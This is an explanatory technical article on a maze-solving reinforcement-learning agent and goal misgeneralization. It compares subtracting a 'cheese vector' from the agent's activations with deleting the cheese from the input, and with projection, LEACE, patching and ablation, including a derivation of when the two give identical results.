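# Subtracting a learned concept from a reinforcement-learning agent's activations, compared with deleting the object from its environment

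## The maze agent and how its decisions are read

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here a neural network that picks actions) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. People usually change what a trained agent does by training it more, but they can also leave the network as it is and alter the numbers it computes while it runs. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network steers a cartoon mouse through mazes, and training left it pursuing a piece of cheese only some of the time. At every step, they subtracted one fixed list of numbers, the "cheese vector", from the network's internal values. The mouse usually stopped going for the cheese, even though the cheese was still in the picture the network received. In some mazes, but not others, the mouse moved just as it would have if someone had erased the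 cheese from that picture.

### The mazes and the training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the network in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They took their mazes from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program can generate an almost endless supply of new levels for these games, and an agent that meets a new maze each time can't rely on memorized routes.

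The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 tiles, and walls fill the rest of the grid around the smaller ones. Procgen carves each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which opens a wall between two cells only if no open route already connects them. The maze therefore has no loops, and exactly one path joins any two open squares. This makes the mouse's choices much easier to study.

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. At each step the network receives a 64 by 64 pixel color image of the entire maze, mouse and cheese included. Since the picture hides nothing, the task needs no memory, as *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) points out for the same game, and the network of Langosco and colleagues has none. It maps the current image to probabilities over actions and then starts afresh on the next image. There are five actions: up, down, left, right and do nothing. (Strictly,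 the network has 15 outputs, because all Procgen games share one controller. In the maze, three of them mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down and seven do nothing, so one adds up the probabilities of the outputs that share a meaning.)

Reaching the cheese earned a reward of +10 and ended the episode. Training used proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that adjusts the network in deliberately small steps to favor actions that turned out better than expected. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes.

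Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network. For version *n*, they placed the cheese at random within the top-right *n* by *n* squares of the maze during training. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the version with *n* = 5, and during testing its cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

### Goal misgeneralization

During training, going to the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward, so the agent had little opportunity to learn the difference. Langosco and colleagues found that a mouse trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner ignores cheese placed elsewhere and competently navigates to the corner. When they placed the cheese across a wider region during training, agents became more likely to find it anywhere in the maze, but the corner still influenced where they went until the region was quite large.

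Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. A mouse that gets through an unfamiliar 25 by 25 maze without a wrong turn but arrives at the wrong square has kept its capabilities, unlike one that bumps into walls. The reward was not at fault, since the designers intended to give +10 for cheese.

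The formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions the agent produces. One explanation treats the agent as pursuing some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for responding to observations that nobody optimized for anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

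Here $\eta$ is a prior, the weight one gives each candidate before looking at the behavior. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial trajectories in a small grid. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a walker that reliably headed to the goal's old position and 0.0674 for one that blundered about when moved from its usual starting point.

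They concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the label for the maze agent depends on observing the mouse's behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition has no formal criterion for low reward. This gap matters for the 5 by 5 agent, which reaches the cheese in most mazes, including most of those where the cheese and the corner lie in different directions. Whether its reward is "low" depends on what one expected of it.

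In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, and settles well below the top-right region. Describing the agent as having two goals, cheese and corner, is therefore also too simple. "Corner" is shorthand for where the mouse tends to go when it doesn't go for the cheese.

A half-misgeneralized agent is the right subject for comparing two ways of removing the cheese. According to Mini and colleagues, the *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region at all, so neither erasing the cheese from the rest of the maze nor subtracting a cheese vector could reduce their cheese-seeking there. The 5 by 5 agent does seek cheese in the rest of the maze to some extent.

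### Arrow plots and the decision square

The network outputs a probability for each possible move, and the mouse's move is drawn at random from those probabilities. A single run therefore gives only a noisy picture of what the network does, and it covers only the squares the mouse visited.

Mini and colleagues instead placed the mouse on every free square in turn, ran the network once for each, and drew the result as an arrow. Writing $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ at square $s$, the arrow has the components

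$$x=\pi(\text{right}\mid s)-\pi(\text{left}\mid s), \qquad y=\pi(\text{up}\mid s)-\pi(\text{down}\mid s)$$

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.70 to right, 0.10 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.10 to doing nothing. The arrow is then (0.60, −0.04), which is long and points almost exactly right. One can follow the arrows from any square to see where the mouse will probably end up. To show what an intervention does, one plots the arrows with and without it, then makes a third plot of the difference at each square, which is blank if the intervention changed nothing visible.

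Different sets of action probabilities can produce the same arrow, because five probabilities that sum to one can vary in four independent ways and an arrow records only two. For example, an arrow of length zero could mean that the mouse will certainly stay put, or that it is equally likely to go left and right. In practice the plots seem good enough for judging by eye, but a blank difference plot is slightly weaker evidence than equal probabilities would be.

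To get a single number per maze, Mini and colleagues used the *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner divide. Since the maze has no loops, there is at most one. Before that square, both destinations require the same moves, so an observer can't tell which one the mouse is heading for. At the decision square, one action leads toward the cheese and another toward the corner, and the probabilities of those actions measure how strongly the mouse favors each destination. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square and can't be used for this measurement. Subtracting the cheese vector sharply lowers the probability of moving toward the cheese at these squares.

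### Predicting which way the mouse goes

To test whether the unmodified mouse chooses between the cheese and the corner at random or based on the maze, Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and recorded one run in each. They excluded mazes with no decision square and mazes with cheese in the trained 5 by 5 region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting "cheese".

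They then tried to beat that forecaster with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of maze features into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3)}}$$

The researchers tested eleven features, nearly all distances between landmarks, and six individually beat the baseline. Many of those six measure almost the same thing, which makes their separate weights unreliable, so the researchers kept the three whose weights, they report, never changed sign over 2,000 random splits of the data. With those three distances, the regression predicts the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

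| Distance | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as each distance increases. The distance from the cheese to the corner contributes most to the prediction. Monte MacDiarmid, a co-author, plotted the raw success rates and found that the mouse always got the cheese in the 5 by 5 patch used in training. Outside that patch, the success rate varied with distance from the corner, but not linearly. He noted that the plot is not direct evidence of causation.

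There is stronger evidence that path distance has a causal effect. Mini and colleagues compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths to the cheese. The network was far less likely to send the mouse to the cheese in the maze with the longer path.

The straight-line distance from decision square to cheese is the surprising one. A mouse has to walk the corridors, so how near the cheese looks through a wall ought to be irrelevant. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates cheese-seeking. The evidence for this is thin. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, called it weak in a separate write-up, while calling the evidence for the other two distances strong. In the thirteen networks with *n* from 3 to 15, the weights for the other two are negative every time, but this one comes out as zero in three networks and positive in a fourth. The paper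 also prints its weight as +0.523 in the regression on all six distances and −0.516 in the regression on three, which is hard to square with a sign that never changed. (It may be a misprint.)

The maze therefore largely determines the agent's choice, though predictions based on the three distances are still wrong for about one maze in six. Some of those errors must come from the random draw of actions, which no feature of the maze could predict. The predictions also come from a fit made after the fact to thousands of runs of one trained agent. Forecasting an agent's goal from its training history is harder, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still studies it in a deliberately simple setting, with agents trained on one or two goal objects.

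### Inside the network

The network has 3.5 million parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. It is a series of *layers*, each of which takes in an array of numbers and computes another. The numbers a layer outputs for a given image are its *activations*. These depend on the maze and the mouse's position, so they change when the mouse moves even one tile.

Fifteen of the layers are *convolutions*. A convolution slides a small filter, typically 3 by 3, across a grid of numbers. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to yellow cheese in one corner responds to it in any other. The grid of results is a *channel*, and a layer with many filters produces many channels, all covering the same maze.

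Because a filter is small, an activation depends on only part of the image, called its *receptive field*. The receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after one 3 by 3 convolution and 5 by 5 after two. The network combines information from the whole maze only near its end, in a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input.

A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) computes $\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. A *residual connection*, or skip connection, adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x+F(x)$ and $x can reach later layers without passing through $F$. In this network, $F$ applies a ReLU, a convolution, another ReLU and another convolution, in that order.

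The architecture takes its name from IMPALA, a 2018 reinforcement-learning system. An IMPALA block starts with a convolution, shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window (max-pooling), and ends with two residual blocks. Each IMPALA block has five convolutions, so the network's three blocks have fifteen. They shrink the grid from 64 by 64 to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8. The fully connected layer comes next, followed by two outputs. One gives the action probabilities, and the other is an estimate of future reward used only in training.

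Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector just after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block. Eight convolutions come before that point and seven after it. The layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total, and the cheese vector has one entry for each activation. Each channel coarsely preserves the layout of the maze, with each cell covering about one and a half tiles of the 25 by 25 maze in each direction.

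The activations at this layer can be negative because they are the direct output of an addition. The next residual block starts with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but the skip connection around that block carries them forward. Anything added or subtracted at this layer can therefore affect the mouse's next move by two routes: through the ReLU, or through the skip connection, which initially avoids any nonlinearity.

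Toward the end of the network, the activations look more like movement directions than a map of the maze. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as directions to go up, right, down or left. When the cheese is in the 5 by 5 region used in training, following these directions leads to it. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often point along the path to the top right instead. In those mazes, the network has apparently already selected the corner over the cheese by the last convolution, which is seven convolutions after the layer that Mini and colleagues edited.

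## Subtracting a vector, deleting the object, and other ways to remove a concept

### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues measured the cheese's effect on this layer's activations by running the network on two pictures of the same maze, identical except that only one contained the cheese. The mouse was on its starting square in both. They recorded the layer's 32,768 activations for each picture, then subtracted each activation without the cheese from the corresponding activation with it. The resulting differences make up the *cheese vector*.

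Write $A(m,c,p)$ for the activations when the maze has wall layout $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $p$. With $\varnothing$ for "no cheese" and $p_0$ for the starting square, the cheese vector is

$$v(m,c)=A(m,c,p_0)-A(m,\varnothing,p_0)$$

A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to the activations at one layer while the network runs, with no retraining. Mini and colleagues used the cheese vector this way:

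$$A'(m,c,p)=A(m,c,p)+\alpha\,v(m,c)$$

$\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the edit, and subtraction is the case $\alpha=-1$. The remaining layers run as usual on the edited activations $A'$ and produce the action probabilities. The activations $A(m,c,p)$ change as the mouse moves, but $v$ is the same at every step. Mini and colleagues compare the edit to an extra bias term, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

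They also tried to tune $\alpha$, but it made no appreciable difference. The choice of layer apparently mattered much more. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, recalled, without rechecking, that he had tried the cheese vector at every layer and got good results only at this one. The published results therefore come from the most favorable layer, and they give no reason to expect subtraction to work halfway through another network.

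Mini and colleagues computed a new "cheese vector" for each maze they tested. No single direction stands for cheese in every maze. They found that a vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. They take this to mean that the vector depends on the cheese's location and not on the walls around it. Because the channels are laid out like the maze, moving the cheese changes which entries of the vector are large. Averaging the vectors of many mazes would presumably spread the cheese signal over the whole map.

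### Where the method came from

The idea came from research on language models, and researchers soon applied it to them as well. Turner had read work on "truth vectors", in which researchers looked for truth and falsehood in the activations of language models, and wondered whether a difference in activations would also give a vector for cheese. Mini and colleagues credit Collin Burns and co-workers (2022) with the term "contrast pair". It means two inputs that differ only in the respect a researcher cares about, such as the maze with cheese and the same maze without it.

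In a later comment on the forum write-up by Mini and colleagues, Turner dates the cheese vector to January 2023, "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors". That is too strong. The maze paper itself takes the phrase "steering vectors" from a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and co-workers, and lists it among the works that steer language models by adding vectors to their activations. Turner does have a good claim to an early forecast. He had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes when he wrote down a 60% probability that the same approach would matter for language models. (He cut this to 35% in early March, after several other vectors failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% five days later.)

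By May 2023, Turner and others had steered the 2019 language model GPT-2-XL by adding a vector to its activations. A version for Meta's Llama 2 followed in January 2024. A later forum post, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, says that the maze work led to the discovery that steering works in language models. That seems true of Turner's own research, though not of the whole field.

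Researchers now build steering vectors from far more data than two pictures. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from a written definition of a concept. A language model turns the definition into five pairs of contrasting prompts, and the researchers combine each pair with 100 questions. They average the resulting 500 activation differences at each layer into one vector. To find the best layer and coefficient, they typically run 50 trials over all layers and nine coefficients between 0.5 and 4.5, and another language model scores the output.

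An average is only useful if the differences point in roughly the same direction. Robertson and colleagues found that they do for some concepts. For others, the prompts agree within each question, but the direction rotates from one question to the next, so the average represents them poorly. Concepts with more rotation tended to need more trials to steer (a correlation of 0.44) and to reach lower best scores (−0.46). These correlations are moderate, so rotation explains only part of the difficulty. The cheese vector is an extreme case of a direction that depends on the input, and Mini and colleagues avoided the problem by never averaging.

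### Removing the cheese from the maze, the picture or the activations

People can mean several things by "removing the cheese", and the differences affect what happens to the mouse.

If someone removes the cheese from the maze itself, the picture shows no cheese, there is no reward to collect, and the episode doesn't end when the mouse steps on the square where the cheese was.

Another method, *deletion*, leaves the cheese in the maze but erases it from the picture the network receives. The network itself doesn't change. If the mouse happens to walk onto the cheese's square, it still earns +10 and the episode ends.

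Subtracting the vector changes neither the maze nor the image of it. The network's earlier layers process that image, cheese included, before the vector is subtracted. Here too, a mouse that walks onto the cheese collects the reward.

The network's action probabilities depend only on the current image, so removing the cheese from the maze affects any single decision in the same way as removing it only from the image. An arrow plot for "no cheese" therefore looks the same in both cases.

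Counting how often the mouse gets the cheese over a whole episode can be misleading. In a maze with no loops, the cheese may lie on the only path to the top-right corner, so a mouse that can't see the cheese will still run into it on the way there. This would be counted as a success, and the same would happen after subtracting the vector. Comparing action probabilities at individual squares is better because it avoids this problem.

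It's tempting to treat deletion as the neutral standard, the way the mouse acts when nothing distracts it. It would be a mistake to lean on that, because a maze without cheese is itself a strange input for this network. Every training maze contained cheese, and reaching it ended the episode, so training never included a picture of a maze with no cheese. Whatever the network does with such a picture is a side effect of what it learned from other pictures. (Cheese far from the top-right corner was also new to the 5 by 5 agent, but at least those pictures contain all the usual ingredients.)

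So the mouse's path after deletion doesn't necessarily reveal an underlying goal of reaching the corner. Subtraction has the same weakness, since half of the cheese vector comes from a run on a maze without cheese. If the network behaves oddly when the cheese is missing, subtraction may well reproduce that behavior. The two interventions would then match without either showing what the mouse does in familiar conditions.

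### The same edit with two activations

Suppose a network has only two activations at the edited layer and that, with the mouse at the start, they are (1, 3) when the cheese is in the picture and (0, 2) when it isn't. The cheese vector is then (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

Subtracting the vector (1, 1) from the activations with cheese gives (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), the same result as deleting the cheese. The two match only when $\alpha=-1$. An $\alpha$ of −0.5 gives (0.5, 2.5), which is halfway there, and an $\alpha$ of −2 overshoots to (−1, 1).

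Another common way to remove a concept is to *project out* its direction. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, define a steering vector as the average activations when a concept is present minus the average when it is absent. One can add a multiple of this vector, as in the maze, or one can remove everything in the activations that lies along it:

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

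The fraction is the number of copies of $v$ that the activations $h$ contain. For $h = (1, 3)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, it is (1 + 3)/(1 + 1) = 2, so projection removes two copies of $v$ and leaves (−1, 1).

This differs from the activations without cheese, (0, 2), which already contain one copy of (1, 1), since (0 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 1. The cheese added only the second copy, but projection removes both. Walls, the mouse and anything else in the picture can also push the activations along the cheese direction, and projection removes their contribution along with the cheese's.

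One could instead *reset* the component to its value without cheese. The activations (1, 3) contain two copies of the vector and the no-cheese state contains one, so a reset removes one copy and gives (0, 2), the same result as subtraction.

Subtraction and resetting come apart when the input has no cheese to begin with. Subtraction turns (0, 2) into (−1, 1), overshooting the no-cheese state by a whole cheese vector, while a reset finds the right value already in place and changes nothing. (That subtraction lands on the same point as projection is a coincidence. It happens because the no-cheese state contains exactly one copy of the vector.)

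The person who subtracts the vector must therefore know that the cheese is there. This is easy in the mazes, because the researchers placed it. It is much harder with a language model, because the concept may or may not come up in the next sentence, and subtraction shifts the activations by the same amount either way. Resetting the activations to their no-cheese value works whether or not the cheese is present, but someone has to supply the correct value.

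### Scaling the edit to the activations

There is some recent evidence on edits that adjust to the input. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, worked with models that answer written questions about images. Such a model converts an image into a sequence of embeddings, each a list of a few thousand numbers. To make the model report a red object as blue, they changed every embedding $h$ to

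$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v_{\text{red}})\,\hat v_{\text{red}}+(h\cdot\hat v_{\text{red}})\,\hat v_{\text{blue}}$$

where $\hat v_{\text{red}}$ and $\hat v_{\text{blue}}$ are vectors of length one. The edit removes however much "red" an embedding contains and adds the same amount of "blue". An embedding with no component along the red direction stays as it is, so nobody needs to choose a coefficient or know in advance which part of the image is red.

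The first half of this edit is a projection, and it has the drawback shown in the two-number example. Savietto and colleagues subtract the overall average activation when they construct a color's vector, but not when they measure the red in an embedding. The edit therefore also moves any background component along the red direction to blue.

The edit still worked. The researchers took 60 real photographs, ten for each of six colors, and made 300 edits that replaced one color with another. In the three models they tested, between 84.7% and 95.7% of the edits led the model to name the new color. These edits used vectors computed from averages, like the cheese vector, but over many images. Vectors from a linear classifier trained to detect each color succeeded only 3.7% of the time in two of the models and 61.1% in the third. A direction can distinguish red images from others even if the model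 doesn't rely on it.

A harder test used drawings with several colored shapes. The model had to stop reporting one object, report another in its place, and keep its report of a third unchanged. With average-based vectors, the success rate was 78.1% in Qwen, 75.3% in Gemma and 35.9% in InternVL. This test is closer to the question about the mouse because it checks for damage as well as the intended effect.

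Still, naming the new color is less demanding than a match, which would require the model to respond to the edited red rose as it does to a photograph of a blue one, including in its confidence and its answers to other questions.

### Zeroing and patching

*Zero ablation* sets chosen activations to zero. In the two-number network, it turns (1, 3) into (0, 0), or into (1, 0) if only the second activation is ablated. Neither is the no-cheese state, because zero need not mean that something is absent. In one of the maze network's channels, activations are typically about −0.2 where there is no cheese and about 0.6 where there is, so zero lies between the two. Zeroing also destroys any other information those activations carried.

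*Activation patching* replaces activations with those from another run of the network. If the other run is the cheese-free one at the starting square, patching gives (0, 2) there, as subtraction does. Mini and colleagues at first used the word "patch" for their own edits, but corrected it in April 2023 because subtracting a vector doesn't replace the activations with another run's. The difference matters once the mouse moves, because subtraction shifts the activations for the mouse's current square, while patching discards them.

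One could also run the network on a cheese-free picture at every new square and patch in all 32,768 activations. This would reproduce deletion exactly, since the later layers receive no other input, but it would be pointless because anyone who can do this could give the network the cheese-free picture directly. Patching is more informative when it replaces only some of the activations. Mini and colleagues tested which channels carry the cheese's location by resampling, in which the replacements come from a different maze.

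### Erasing a concept so that nothing can detect it

Concept erasure aims to make it impossible to tell from the activations whether there was any cheese, whereas deleting the cheese is meant to get the network to act as it would without cheese.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a well-known method for removing a concept from activations. *LEACE* (2023) counts a concept as erased if no linear classifier can predict it from the activations better than always making the same guess would. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The paper proves that a concept is erased in this sense exactly when the average activations are the same with the concept as without it.

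By this standard, subtraction doesn't erase the concept. In the example, subtracting the cheese vector from both states turns (1, 3) into (0, 2) and (0, 2) into (−1, 1). The two states are still one cheese vector apart, so a classifier that could distinguish them before can still do so with a new threshold. Subtraction removes the cheese only because people apply it just to mazes that have cheese.

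LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, on average, in squared distance. Its formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Read from the right, the formula first subtracts the average $\mathbb{E}[X]$ from the activations $x$. The matrix $W$ then "whitens" the result, rescaling it so that the data vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The formula then subtracts this part from $x$.

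Suppose half of the inputs give (1, 3) and the other half (0, 2). The overall average is (0.5, 2.5), and all the variation lies along the cheese vector, so LEACE sends both states to (0.5, 2.5). No classifier can then tell them apart, but the network is in a state halfway between cheese and no cheese, which it never produces by itself. The method doesn't imply that the mouse would then act as it does when the cheese is deleted. LEACE would even change the mouse's behavior in a maze that never had cheese.

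Gaintseva and colleagues prove that projecting out a steering vector is a special case of LEACE when the activations average zero and are white. Projection had trouble earlier because the activations didn't average zero. Subtracting their average turns (1, 3) into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2) into (−0.5, −0.5). Projection then sends both to zero, the new average, as LEACE does.

They also discuss removing twice the projection, which reflects the activations to the opposite side and is supposed to replace a concept with its absence. If the activations are measured from the average, this takes (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, −0.5), the no-cheese state. Without subtracting the average first, it takes (1, 3) to (−3, −1), which is farther from (0, 2) than (1, 3) is.

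*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out another limitation of linear erasure: a nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept afterwards. For example, an activation might be 0 without cheese and either +1 or −1, equally often, with it. The averages are equal, so a linear classifier trained on this activation can't detect the cheese, but the absolute value is 0 without cheese and 1 with it. A network can compute the absolute value with two ReLUs, as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The maze network has several ReLUs after the edited layer, so its later layers might still use information about the cheese even if no linear classifier could detect it at that layer.

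### When the mouse leaves the starting square

The calculations so far are for the mouse's starting square, where the cheese vector comes from. Now suppose the mouse has reached the top-right corner with the cheese still in the picture, and the activations there are (0, 0). Every operation in the table still uses the numbers from the starting square.

| Operation | Start, with cheese: (1, 3) | Start, no cheese: (0, 2) | Corner, with cheese: (0, 0) |
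|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | needs another run |
| Subtraction | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Projection | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Reset to the no-cheese value | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Patching from the no-cheese run | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| LEACE | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Subtraction and resetting gave identical results for the cheese at the start, but in the corner they move the activations in opposite directions. Subtraction always removes one cheese vector. A reset is meant to leave one copy of the vector in total, so it adds one in the corner, where the activations contain none.

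Which of them is right depends on what the network computes in the corner when there is no cheese, which can't be determined from the two runs at the starting square. If it computes (−1, −1), the cheese has the same effect in the corner as at the start, and subtraction gives the same result as deletion. If it computes (0, 0), the cheese has no effect on the activations in the corner, so subtraction removes a contribution the cheese didn't make.

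## When subtraction must reproduce deletion

The cheese vector is the activations with cheese minus the activations without it. Subtracting it from the activations with cheese therefore seems bound to give the activations without cheese:

$$\text{cheese}-(\text{cheese}-\text{no cheese})=\text{no cheese}$$

The later layers would then receive exactly what they receive from a picture without cheese, so the mouse would have to act as if someone had deleted the cheese. A match between subtraction and deletion would then be trivial and give no information about the network.

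The researchers anticipated this objection in their forum write-up of the maze work. They reply that the identity holds only on the mouse's starting square, because both halves of the vector were computed there. They also subtract the same vector at every other square, where the activations with cheese differ from those at the start, so the terms need not cancel.

This is correct, but it leaves open where the identity still holds once the mouse moves. It might fail one step from the start, or it might hold over most of the maze for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. The researchers give no condition for either outcome in the write-up or the paper. The derivation below starts from the paper's definitions but doesn't come from the paper or any other publication.

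### The interaction term

Let $D(p)$ be the cheese's effect on the activations when the mouse is at square $p$:

$$D(p)=A(m,c,p)-A(m,\varnothing,p)$$

The cheese vector is this effect at the starting square, $D(p_0)$. The activations with cheese are the no-cheese activations plus $D(p)$, so subtracting the vector gives

$$A(m,c,p)-D(p_0)=A(m,\varnothing,p)+\big[D(p)-D(p_0)\big]$$

Deletion gives $A(m,\varnothing,p)$ alone. The bracket, called the *interaction term*, is the whole difference between the two interventions at this layer. If it is zero, the later layers get the same input under both interventions, so the action probabilities must be identical.

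In the top-right corner of the two-number network, the interaction term is zero if the activations without cheese are (−1, −1), and it is (−1, −1) if they are (0, 0).

The same term can be rearranged:

$$D(p)-D(p_0)=\big[A(m,c,p)-A(m,c,p_0)\big]-\big[A(m,\varnothing,p)-A(m,\varnothing,p_0)\big]$$

Each bracket is now the effect of moving the mouse from the start to $p$, once with cheese in the maze and once without. So subtraction is exact whenever the mouse's move changes the activations by the same amount in both cases. Statisticians also use "interaction" this way, for two causes whose joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The cheese and the mouse may each change the activations enormously without any interaction between them.

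The walls cancel out because both pictures show the same maze. But if someone takes the vector from maze $m$ and subtracts it in maze $m'$, the error is $D_{m'}(p)-D_m(p_0)$, which also includes any difference the walls make to the cheese's effect.

A nonzero interaction term $I$ doesn't always produce a visible mismatch. The mismatch depends on the difference between $g(A_\varnothing+I)$ and $g(A_\varnothing)$, where $g$ is the function computed by all the layers after the edit and $A_\varnothing$ is the no-cheese state. If $I$ is large but the later layers barely respond to changes in that direction, the mouse acts almost as it does after deletion.

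The network's last step, which turns action scores into probabilities, also makes some errors easier to notice than others. A change in the scores matters most when the probabilities are close together. Suppose there are only two serious options and the interaction term lowers one option's score by 1 relative to the other. If that option's probability was 0.99, it falls to 0.97, but if it was 0.50, it falls to 0.27. A fork where the mouse is undecided is therefore a much stricter test than a corridor where it is nearly certain to keep walking, because in the corridor subtraction can disturb the network quite a lot and still leave the difference plot blank.

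When the researchers added random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese vector, the mouse's behavior became somewhat incoherent, so the later layers are sensitive to at least some disturbances of that size. If subtraction closely matches deletion over a whole maze, including the forks, the interaction term is therefore probably much smaller than the cheese vector, or it lies in directions that have little effect on the later layers.

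### How far the mouse must be from the cheese

In a convolutional network, the interaction term must be zero for many activations, whatever the weights are. When the mouse moves from the start to $p$, the picture changes at only those two squares. An activation whose receptive field contains neither square can't change. If its receptive field contains the cheese, the cheese affects it by the same amount as before, $D(p)=D(p_0)$, so the interaction term is zero.

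An activation whose receptive field doesn't contain the cheese also can't make subtraction differ from deletion, because $D$ is zero there wherever the mouse is. So only activations whose receptive fields contain the cheese and at least one of the two mouse squares can make the results differ.

An object's *footprint* is the set of activations its pixels can affect. The interaction term can be nonzero only where the cheese's footprint overlaps the mouse's, with the mouse at either its starting square or its current one.

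The researchers calculated the cheese's footprint at the layer they edited. Cheese in the top-left corner of the picture can affect only a 5 by 5 block of each channel's 16 by 16 grid, or 25 of 256 activations. Cheese in the middle can affect a 10 by 10 block, or 100 of 256. The corner block is smaller only because the edge of the picture cuts it off, and it extends just as far into the maze.

The mouse's pixels pass through the same layers as the cheese's, so its footprint is the same size. Two blocks that are each 10 cells wide can't overlap if their centers are at least 10 cells apart along one axis. The grid has 16 cells for 25 tiles, so 10 cells span about 15.6 tiles. If the cheese is 16 or more tiles from both mouse squares along one axis, the interaction term is zero in every channel and subtraction exactly reproduces deletion. Straight-line distance isn't enough because the footprints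 are square. A mouse 12 columns and 12 rows from the cheese is about 17 tiles away in a straight line, but the blocks can still overlap at a corner.

This condition is hard to meet in a maze at most 25 tiles wide. In the largest maze, with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the start in the bottom-left corner is 24 columns away, which is enough. The guarantee then covers every mouse position at least 16 columns to the left of the cheese or 16 rows above it, which is 369 of the 625 tiles, counting walls. If the cheese is in the center, the guarantee covers only the starting square, where the identity holds anyway. In a maze less than 17 tiles wide, no two squares are far enough apart.

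The guarantee applies to a decision square only if the cheese is at least 16 tiles from that square along one axis, which is possible only in a large maze.

Even 16 tiles may be too few. The researchers plotted the corner footprint using only nonzero activations, but the network's layers allow slightly wider footprints. If the pooling windows are 3 by 3 with a stride of 2, as they usually are in IMPALA networks, an activation at the edited layer can depend on a patch 45 pixels wide. Each tile is 64/25 = 2.56 pixels wide, so the patch spans nearly 18 tiles.

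A network with the same layers but random weights would also give identical action probabilities under subtraction and deletion at these distances, so the triviality objection applies beyond the starting square. A match is evidence about what the network learned when the mouse is near the cheese, but not when it is far from the cheese in a large maze.

The cheese's distance from the start affects where errors should appear. If the cheese is far from the start, the vector contains the cheese's effect with no mouse nearby, so subtraction can go wrong only when the mouse approaches the cheese. If the cheese is near the start, the vector contains the cheese's effect with the mouse nearby, so subtraction makes the same small error at every square far from the cheese.

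### Closer than the guarantee

Subtraction might still come very close to deletion when the footprints overlap, because influence at the edge of a footprint is usually weak. For example, suppose a single row of pixels passes through eight convolutions with filters three pixels wide, with no pooling or skip connections. Each convolution triples the number of routes, so $3^8=6{,}561$ routes lead from the pixels to one activation. Of these, 1,107 start at the pixel directly below the activation, and only one starts at each end of its receptive field. In a two-dimensional image, the central pixel has over 1.2 million routes and a corner pixel still has one.

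Counting routes gives a reason to expect the interaction to fade well before 16 tiles, but it doesn't prove that this happens in a particular network, because training could give the rare routes very large weights.

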